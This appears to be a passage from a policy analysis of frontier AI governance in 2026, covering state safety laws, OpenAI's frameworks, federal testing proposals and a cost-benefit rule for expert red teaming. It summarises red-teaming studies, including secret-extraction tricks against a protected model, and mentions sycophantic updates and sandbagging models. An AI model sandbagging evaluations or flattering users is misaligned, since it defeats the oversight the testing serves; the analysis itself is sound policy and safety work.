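The Code also applies after release. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception avoids duplicate work when the new model replaces the old one, but customers may keep using the old one much longer than a month.

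### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. When the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require anyone to red team the model, but the published summary would show if no outsider had tested it.

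New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
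| Companies with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. OpenAI has argued that the three states' laws share common requirements and that Congress could build on them. But in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the existing state laws, voluntary commitments and EU Code don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining them would take substantial work.

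In California, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so a company could decide that paying it costs less than delaying a release. Being found to have broken the law would probably hurt the company more than the fine, especially with business customers and in other lawsuits.

### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

In California before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked criticism. Now the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to follow the framework it published under state law, so the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex mattered legally.

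The law also makes precise promises riskier for companies. Suppose a company's framework says that two outside teams will attack its safeguards for four weeks before every major release. If one team finishes after three weeks, the company has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty. A company that writes only that it "may seek external testing where appropriate" can release a model without any outside testing and still comply. A lawyer would therefore probably advise the first company to use the vaguer wording.

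The law limits this somewhat. A company's framework must address the use of outside evaluators, and the company can't make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or about catastrophic risks. The release report would also show that the second company used no outside evaluators. But a company can describe its approach without committing to anything, and it can change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so on a literal reading, it could drop a testing promise, release a model the next day and announce the change weeks later.

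A legislature could require each framework to specify which releases get tested, who tests them, and what result would stop a release. This could reduce companies' incentive to be vague without the legislature having to design the tests itself. Companies could still choose weak answers, but outsiders could compare them.

### OpenAI's separate document for legal duties

OpenAI created its Frontier Governance Framework to meet these laws. OpenAI describes it as its frontier AI framework under California's law and as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU's Code requires. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and covers practices that go beyond the law.

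The two documents define severe harm differently. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI took the lower figures from California's law, but the law also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

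The lower threshold probably changes less than it seems. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three risk tiers, and its descriptions of the upper two in cybersecurity and biology closely follow the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework. A model that could help cause 60 deaths, but couldn't meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, would still be in the lowest biological tier.

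The Frontier Governance Framework leaves out two of the firmest promises in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: the halt clause for Critical models and the requirement for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under California's law, the state would find it harder to penalise OpenAI for breaking either promise. The state could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public, or that the two documents belong together, since OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases.

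There is a reasonable case for having two documents, one enforceable and one more ambitious. The EU and California use different definitions, and a company may be more willing to publish ambitious goals if it isn't penalized for each one it misses. But a reader could easily mistake the ambitious document for the enforceable one. Anthropic has also written a separate compliance framework for California's law. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as evidence that companies will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real".

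### Voluntary testing in the United States

Federal policy has relied mainly on voluntary testing since July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made commitments at the White House. They promised to red-team models internally and externally, but only models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4. A cheaper model that matched GPT-4 would not have been covered, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking its promise.

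President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to give the government the results of their red team tests. The order did not require them to run any particular test or give officials a way to block a release on safety grounds. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

CAISI now carries out the government's own tests. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that CAISI announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. She objects that CAISI isn't an independent evaluator, because it depends on the companies' consent and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She also argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

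In early June 2026, the White House issued an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, that kept testing before release voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called instead for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

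Despite the voluntary system, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, explains that another company had found a jailbreak and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. In June, it also asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the result as a licensing scheme in all but name.

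The Fable 5 case shows the main problem with combining voluntary tests and improvised orders. A developer can cooperate with every evaluation and still lose its product overnight, while a rival with a similar weakness keeps selling. Sexton doubts that the government would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, even though AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in that model. The two cases may not be equivalent, because jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock, but nobody outside the government can tell without published criteria.

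On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

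The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by involving each company's board and asking companies to monitor models during training as well as after release. But it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a common testing method. One company could hire an evaluator to attack its safeguards for two months, another could hire one to review its paperwork, and both could say they had met the accord's third layer. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might reduce these differences.

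### Audits without a decision on release

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require outside audits of the leading developers twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Audits every six months would also be too infrequent to keep up with model releases.

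The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would have the government license private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed such audits.

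Sexton points out that neither proposal requires anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe enough. The emergency power would help if an auditor happened to find a serious problem in time, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that no auditor had examined yet.

### Proposals for mandatory testing before release

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. Under it, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan observes that the evaluation requirement would therefore hold only if CAISI could keep up.

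The duty could weaken quickly if CAISI has too few evaluation teams. Suppose five developers each make eight covered releases a year, and CAISI has two teams that each need 30 days per model. The teams can finish about 24 evaluations a year, so at least 16 of the 40 models would be released without a completed evaluation. Doubling the number of teams would provide enough capacity on average, but releases often come close together, so some models could still have to wait for a free team. If the deadline were also 30 days, the evaluations of those models would finish late.

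A deadline is still useful, because without one the government could block a model by never finishing its work. Two changes would make the deadline safer. The countdown could pause whenever the developer was late in providing access, and CAISI could get a fixed extension if its first results suggested that the model had crossed a capability threshold. CAISI would then have to justify each delay, but a model that already looked dangerous could not be released just because CAISI was too busy to finish on time.

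Sexton proposes a stronger rule that would bar the sale of any frontier model that fails its review. CAISI or licensed private auditors would conduct the review, with access to classified information about threats. Companies that defend critical infrastructure could get a model before the public does. Any decision to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible.

ARI sets out minimum conditions for any federal law. Developers would have to test and red team a model before public release to confirm how dangerous its capabilities are, and add adequate safeguards if necessary. The government would set the standards and at first provide the independent checks, then gradually hand those checks to approved private firms if a healthy market developed. In the most serious cases, the government could restrict or stop a release through a defined procedure.

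ARI argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. This is truer of the American state laws than of the EU's, since Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged Senate leaders to adopt binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked for more examination of models before companies use them internally.

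| Proposal | Who would examine the model | Who could block its release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, before release | Nobody at CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private auditors, with no required decision before release | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| Third Way, August 2026 | CAISI or licensed private auditors, before release | The reviewing body or the government, depending on the design |
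| ARI | The developer, with independent checks by the government at first | The government, in the most serious cases |

### Capacity, delay and political control

Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too little to assess models systematically and wants at least $100 million a year. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than creating an industry of private assessors. But she also points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI with little or no human involvement. A law could require tests for both, but passing them would mean little until the methods improved.

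Delay is the main drawback for developers. Frontier models appear every few months, and Sexton acknowledges that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Limiting the duty to a few frontier models and setting deadlines would reduce the delay. Sexton also suggests using licensed private auditors to balance oversight with the pace of the industry. But the developers would pay the auditors, who might hesitate to fail a customer's flagship product. The government could assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fee, which would weaken the incentive to be lenient.

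Political control is a harder problem. An administration with the power to stop releases could use it against a company it disliked, or approve a friendly company's model too easily. Sexton replies that the government already has an informal veto, as the Fable 5 directive showed, so a law with published criteria would constrain a power that officials now use at their discretion. This reply is strong if the law also requires written reasons and gives developers a quick way to appeal. Private auditors would offer less protection than they appear to, because a political appointee still makes the final decision under the FRONTIER Act.

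Replacing state laws too early could also leave a gap in regulation. OpenAI's blueprint would have federal law override the states' rules on frontier safety. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI has the standards and methods to replace them. One solution would be to keep each state law in force until the matching federal duty is operating.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

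By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for rules that included mandatory evaluations before a model is deployed, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on how far developers can advance without adequate safeguards.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would apply only to frontier companies and would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of progress. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal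 use that posed an unacceptable risk.

Companies would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. A rule like this might have covered the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach. However, an assessment at the start of training can't include red teaming the model, because the model doesn't exist yet. Red teamers could instead attack the isolation and monitoring around the training run.

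Amodei would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. The wait would give evaluators time to study the model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days after training ends, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Two weeks would be too short for many expert studies. The trial also applies only to research aimed at making the next generation more capable, so it doesn't delay a public release.

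OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles. One is Altman and Brockman's proposed requirement to demonstrate safeguards before each capability threshold. The other is a limit, which can change over time, on how far AI exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

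Companies can calculate perplexity often and with little compute, but their results would be comparable only if they used the same text and method. Perplexity could also fail to reflect improvements from reinforcement learning or better tools, which can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI says it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and those would have to detect such gains.

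Amodei's proposal is closer to a workable law because he specifies what regulators could do when a model fails. OpenAI names no enforcer, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the limits a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. But Amodei doesn't propose specific capability thresholds either, leaving them to a qualified agency. Zvi supports mandatory tests but points out that the major developers already test their models before release, so a new requirement will matter only if a bad result has consequences.

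Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would make release testing unnecessary for such models, but someone would still have to test models to determine which ones the ban covered.

Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law. Under that approach, a developer that passed every required test could still have to defend in court its decision to release the model.

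## Weighing a test of every candidate against its cost

A company or legislature that wants expert red teaming can require it for every release candidate or only for some. Testing every candidate should catch more dangerous models, but each test uses money, time and specialists who could be working on something else. The right choice depends on how often automated tests miss a dangerous model and how much harm follows when they do.

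### The case for testing every candidate

Triggers work only for dangers that somebody has thought to measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that developers carry out extensive open-ended red teaming, with both their own staff and outsiders. The paper gives the example of long context, a model's ability to take in a great deal of text at once. A developer who tests only the biology a model learned in training would miss what the model can learn from papers that a user gives it.

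The best argument against testing every candidate is that new kinds of harm mostly come with new kinds of model or new features, such as long context. Open-ended testing of each new flagship and major feature would probably find most of these harms at a much lower cost. It would miss some, since GPT-4o became sycophantic through an ordinary update.

A company that wants to launch also has a reason to find that no trigger applies. In 2024, OpenAI's framework called for human evaluators, including biologists and outside auditors, if the company considered the risks high enough. According to a Washington Post story reprinted by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and the company invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. A member of the preparedness team said that a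 week was enough but that the timing had been "squeezed", and OpenAI denied cutting corners. The schedule left very little time for more work if a result required it, though nothing in the story suggests that anyone changed a result to avoid a trigger.

A mandatory test would not remove this pressure, because a company could still rush it, so the rule would also need to set a minimum length for the test. OpenAI did take one useful precaution with GPT-4o by agreeing in advance to launch an earlier, already tested version if the evaluations found anything alarming.

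Testing every candidate could also produce comparable records. If experts examine only the models that look suspicious, nobody can tell whether a company's models are generally becoming harder to attack. But Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that frequent testing alone doesn't make records comparable. They reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including length, subject and the definition of harm. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

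The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For each version, the same attacking model made 100 attacks on each of five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad kind of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. Success rates were also higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm.

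Two developers could therefore report different success rates for equally safe models. Because the attackers were AI models, the study doesn't establish how large the effect would be with human attackers. The argument for comparable records supports using a fixed protocol with published instructions, which a company could do even if it tested only a sample of its releases.

### The case for testing selectively

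Experts are scarce, and so are the company employees who work with them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testing needs staff to set up secure access, and that the people with the right experience may not have time. They suggest standard protocols and a single liaison for each evaluation, which would reduce the administrative work but would not create more specialists in dangerous pathogens. If those specialists had to examine every small update, they would have less time for a model close to a threshold. This is probably the most persuasive argument for selective testing.

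Requiring a test of every candidate could also produce shallow tests. Anthropic gave AISI three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026, according to miclchen's newsletter post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of the same model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. A less scrupulous tester could have run a few prompts and reported no serious findings, which would have satisfied a rule that required only "an outside test".

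A minimum duration for testing would help. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. But if every candidate must be tested, a longer minimum takes more of experts' time and delays releases further. Twenty business days is about four weeks, longer than the gap between some of OpenAI's releases.

Campos and colleagues argue that developers can avoid much of the delay by preparing before the final training run. Staff can describe the likely routes to harm, set thresholds and predict which safeguards they will need, leaving only measurement and open-ended red teaming for the finished model. OpenAI did some of this for GPT-4o, when it held dry runs a few weeks before the launch.

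Some opponents of compulsory outside testing would rather rely on work done after release. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register on a draft of the EU Code, objects to giving outside evaluators "sufficient time", engineering support and computing budgets on request. It recommends outside research, responsible disclosure of flaws and bug bounties, which pay people for the faults they report. These methods can attract far more testers than a company could hire. But they begin once the public has the model, so they suit faults that a developer can correct before much harm occurs.

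A rule that requires testing before every release would also delay releases that make a model safer. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak on Monday and the developer has a more resistant version ready by Friday. A required four-week test would leave the weaker version in use for another month. The rule could let a developer ship an urgent fix first and test it afterwards, or return to a version that has already passed. To stop companies from describing ordinary updates as fixes, the exception should apply only to changes that address a recorded fault.

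### How long testers get and what they cost

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced its testing time. The report compared six months for GPT-4 with only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) attributes the claim to eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers. One current tester called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. These articles all draw on the same report, so they don't confirm one another.

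Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. Both sides may be right about different kinds of test. A program can repeat a known test in hours, but TechBriefly reports that testers found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. Testers were still inventing their methods then, so they might make a similar discovery faster now, though probably not always within days.

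The periods that miclchen collected vary a lot and don't show a steady decline. They should be treated with some caution, because miclchen compiled them with an AI model and only spot-checked the results.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
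| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR also says it received GPT-4.5 a week before release. None of the testing periods in the table reaches 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest. METR got access four weeks before launch and spent three of them on the evaluation. The table leaves out models whose developers didn't disclose a testing period, and those periods may have been longer or shorter.

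Developers publish much less about money. The Sun Journal reported that, according to a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, having human evaluators ready in different cities for GPT-4o had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fees can also understate the cost of testing. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Someone other than the developer therefore pays for its researchers' time.

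A rough calculation suggests that delay costs a company more than testers' fees. If 65 specialists each worked 20 hours at $150 an hour, their fees would total $195,000. If the new model would add $1 million a day to profit, a ten-day delay would cost $10 million, about 50 times as much. These rates are invented, but the gap is large enough that a company should usually spend more on testers if that lets it finish sooner.

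### Automated and human red teaming compared

If programs could do what experts do, a company could test every candidate thoroughly at little cost. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study to compare automated and manual attacks directly. The researchers work at Dreadnode, a company with a commercial interest in automated security testing. Its practice site, Crucible, sets puzzles in which users attack a protected model, for example to make it reveal a secret. The researchers analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles over 400 days, and used activity patterns and AI judges to separate automated attacks from manual ones.

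Attackers who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. But the manual attackers were faster when they succeeded, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6.

Two of the solutions show what each method tends to miss. A program got a model to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, using a request that misspelled the table's name. Few people would have kept trying through 613 failures. In another puzzle, a person got the secret on the twelfth attempt by asking the model to write only the answer to a riddle and promising to guess the riddle. That kind of reframing is harder to find by varying earlier prompts.

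The difference of about 22 percentage points is a poor estimate of what automation adds. Users chose their own methods, and those able to write attack programs were probably more skilled to begin with. People also had little reason to automate a puzzle they could solve in a few minutes. Of the 347 cases the researchers counted as automated, 187 also included manual work. The puzzles also suit programs because it is obvious whether the attacker has obtained the secret, whereas judging whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen takes expertise.

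*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives further reasons to distrust such comparisons between human and automated attackers. Many entrants in open competitions have little experience or submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average entrant's results understate what a skilled team could do. Programs can also make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, so the two groups' success rates per attempt aren't comparable.

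*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs, which automated methods find by using a model's internal workings. Combining human and automated ideas also helps. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that succeeded 75% of the time with attacks designed by people, 78% with attacks it had devised itself, and either 82% or 86% with both, as the paper gives two figures for the combination.

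Automation's speed is easier to establish. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that an automated system carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, compared with weeks for the usual approach. About 85% of the attacks succeeded. But no human team attacked the same model for comparison, and the exercise started from 68 stated goals, so it shows how quickly a program can pursue a known concern.

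People also have to check what the programs report. In one three-minute run described in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), a program reported 26 findings, but only five were real attacks, all of one type. The study's figures for manual red teaming come from earlier literature, so they are weak evidence about which method is more accurate.

Automation therefore makes broad, repeated attacks cheap enough to run on every candidate. None of these studies tests whether a program would detect a harm that nobody had described in advance, and finding such harms is the main reason to bring in people.

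### A decision rule

Suppose a release has passed the automated screen, so no trigger requires expert testing. Red teaming it is still worthwhile if

p × d × a × L > C

where

- p is the chance that the model crossed a capability threshold anyway;
- d is the chance that the red teamers detect this;
- a is the share of the loss that the developer then avoids, by adding safeguards or cancelling the release;
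- L is the expected loss from releasing such a model unprotected;
- C is the cost of the test, including delay.

In the earlier illustration, the screen cleared 14.6 models a year, of which 0.2 were dangerous, so p is about 1.4%. Suppose the experts detect half of the dangerous models they examine, the developer then avoids 80% of the loss, and the test costs $10 million. The test prevents 0.014 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.56%, of L on average, so it pays for itself if L is more than about $1.8 billion.

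That is close to a 1% chance of $200 billion in harm. The Preparedness Framework addresses losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. On these numbers, a developer should red team every cleared release if it thinks an unprotected model above a threshold has more than about a 1% chance of causing such a loss.

The result changes a lot with p and C. The table shows the value of L at which the test breaks even, with d and a held constant.

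| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous (p) | Test costs $1 million | Test costs $10 million | Test costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | $1.8 billion | $18 billion | $180 billion |
| 1.4% | $180 million | $1.8 billion | $18 billion |
| 5% | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |

The top row is for a screen that catches 99% of dangerous models instead of 90%. Improving the screen that much makes expert tests of cleared models about ten times harder to justify, so better automated tests can partly substitute for expert testing of every model. The bottom row could describe a model that scored just below a threshold.

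Nobody has published good measurements of any of these inputs for a frontier developer. To estimate p, a developer would need to know how often its screen misses dangerous models. It could estimate d by giving experts a mix of models it already knows are dangerous and models that are not, and counting how many of the dangerous ones they identify. The value of a depends on whether the developer acts on a bad result and whether its safeguards work. The developer could calculate most of C from its own accounts. L is the hardest to estimate, because there is no record of comparable disasters from which to work out a rate.

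The rule still helps show where people disagree. Someone who accepts the other numbers but opposes the test must think L is below $1.8 billion, and others can ask why.

The result also depends on who does the calculation, because the developer bears most of C while the public would bear most of L. If a developer expected to pay for only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the test would be worthwhile to the company only if L exceeded about $36 billion. A company acting in its own interest would then skip many tests that are worthwhile for society, even if it estimated every input honestly.

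A short test can be worthwhile even when a full one is not. Suppose a $1 million short test detects 10% of dangerous models, while the full $10 million test detects 50%. The short test breaks even when L is about $900 million. The full test costs $9 million more and detects another 40% of dangerous models, so the extra spending breaks even when L is about $2 billion. If L is between these two values, the developer should run only the short test.

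Campos and colleagues prefer to start with a fixed limit on risk, ideally one set by regulators. One example they give is a yearly chance of at most 10% that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They note that aviation limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. A fixed limit can lead to a different decision. If 0.2 dangerous models get past the screen each year and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the yearly risk is 0.2%. Expert tests of every cleared model would reduce it to 0.12%. If the limit were 0.1%, the developer would need a better screen or stronger safeguards as well, whatever the tests cost.

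### Which releases justify a full test

A developer can't calculate p and L precisely for each release, but it can observe things that raise or lower them.

| What to look at | Why it matters | A full test is more worthwhile when |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in capability | Raises p | The model is much better than the last one that experts examined |
| New tools | Raise p and L | The model can now run code, browse or control other systems |
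| Breadth of access | Raises L | Anyone can use the model, or customers can fine-tune it |
| Reversibility | Lowers L | The developer can't withdraw the model after release |
| Age of the last test | Raises p | New attacks or better ways of using the model have appeared since |
| Quality of the screen | Lowers p | The automated tests are saturated, or the model may be sandbagging |

Whether a release can be reversed should count heavily in the decision. A developer can restrict a dangerous hosted model within days but can't recall published weights. A full test before publishing the weights of a model near the frontier would therefore be justified in most cases, even after a good result on the screen.

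By contrast, suppose a developer changes only the tone of a hosted model that experts tested last month, and p is 0.05%. A $10 million test would then break even only if L were $50 billion, so the developer should spend that money elsewhere.

These criteria can also determine how much access outside evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. For a minor update or a low-risk model, evaluators might only send prompts and read the answers. For a significant jump in capability, they would get substantial information about the model and limited access to its internal workings. Full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, might suit a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the results. More access should raise d, because evaluators can look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. It also increases the risk of leaks, which the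 researchers think companies can probably control with secure interfaces and legal agreements.

### A mixed design

A rule could require a short exercise for every candidate, a full expert test when a trigger applies, and full tests of a few cleared releases chosen at random. Suppose the short exercise costs $200,000 and the full test $10 million. If a developer has 20 releases a year, and the screen flags 5.4 of them on average, fully testing those and three others chosen at random would bring the total to about $88 million a year, compared with $200 million for full tests of all 20.

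The short exercise would mainly look for unexpected harms. A few outside specialists could explore the model freely for two days while programs repeated known attacks and tried variations on anything the specialists found. Given Feffer and colleagues' results, it would make sense to use one set of very broad instructions and another that names specific harms, and to publish both where that is safe. If a tester reported a severe problem, or an unease they couldn't explain, as some testers did before GPT-4o's sycophantic update, the developer would have to investigate before release.

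The random tests have a clear benefit even if they rarely find anything, because a product team that persuaded itself that no trigger applied would still face about a one in five chance of a full test. Over five such releases, the chance of at least one full test would be about two in three. Someone outside the product team would have to make the selection early enough for the company to plan for the delay.

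Random tests would rarely catch a miss, as the screening example showed, so they are a slow way to measure the screen's errors. To be reasonably confident that p is below 1.4%, a developer would need to run about 214 full tests of cleared models without finding a dangerous one, even if the experts never made a mistake. That would take 71 years at three tests a year. Five developers could pool their results and finish in about 14 years, but their screens differ and would change many times in that period.

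Developers can learn faster if they record how capable the experts found each model, not only whether it was dangerous. If experts regularly got much more capability out of cleared models than the automated suite did, the developer would have evidence within a year or two that its indicative thresholds were too high. If the developer also tested models that scored close to a threshold more often than the rest, it would have to set the odds of testing each model in advance and adjust for them afterwards so that the results represented all cleared releases.

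The developer must not be able to leave the scheme when a result looks bad. In METR's review of four companies in early 2026, each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR understandably offered this to encourage companies to join a pilot. In a permanent scheme, a silent exit would remove the results that matter most, so the rule should require the company to announce any test it does not finish.
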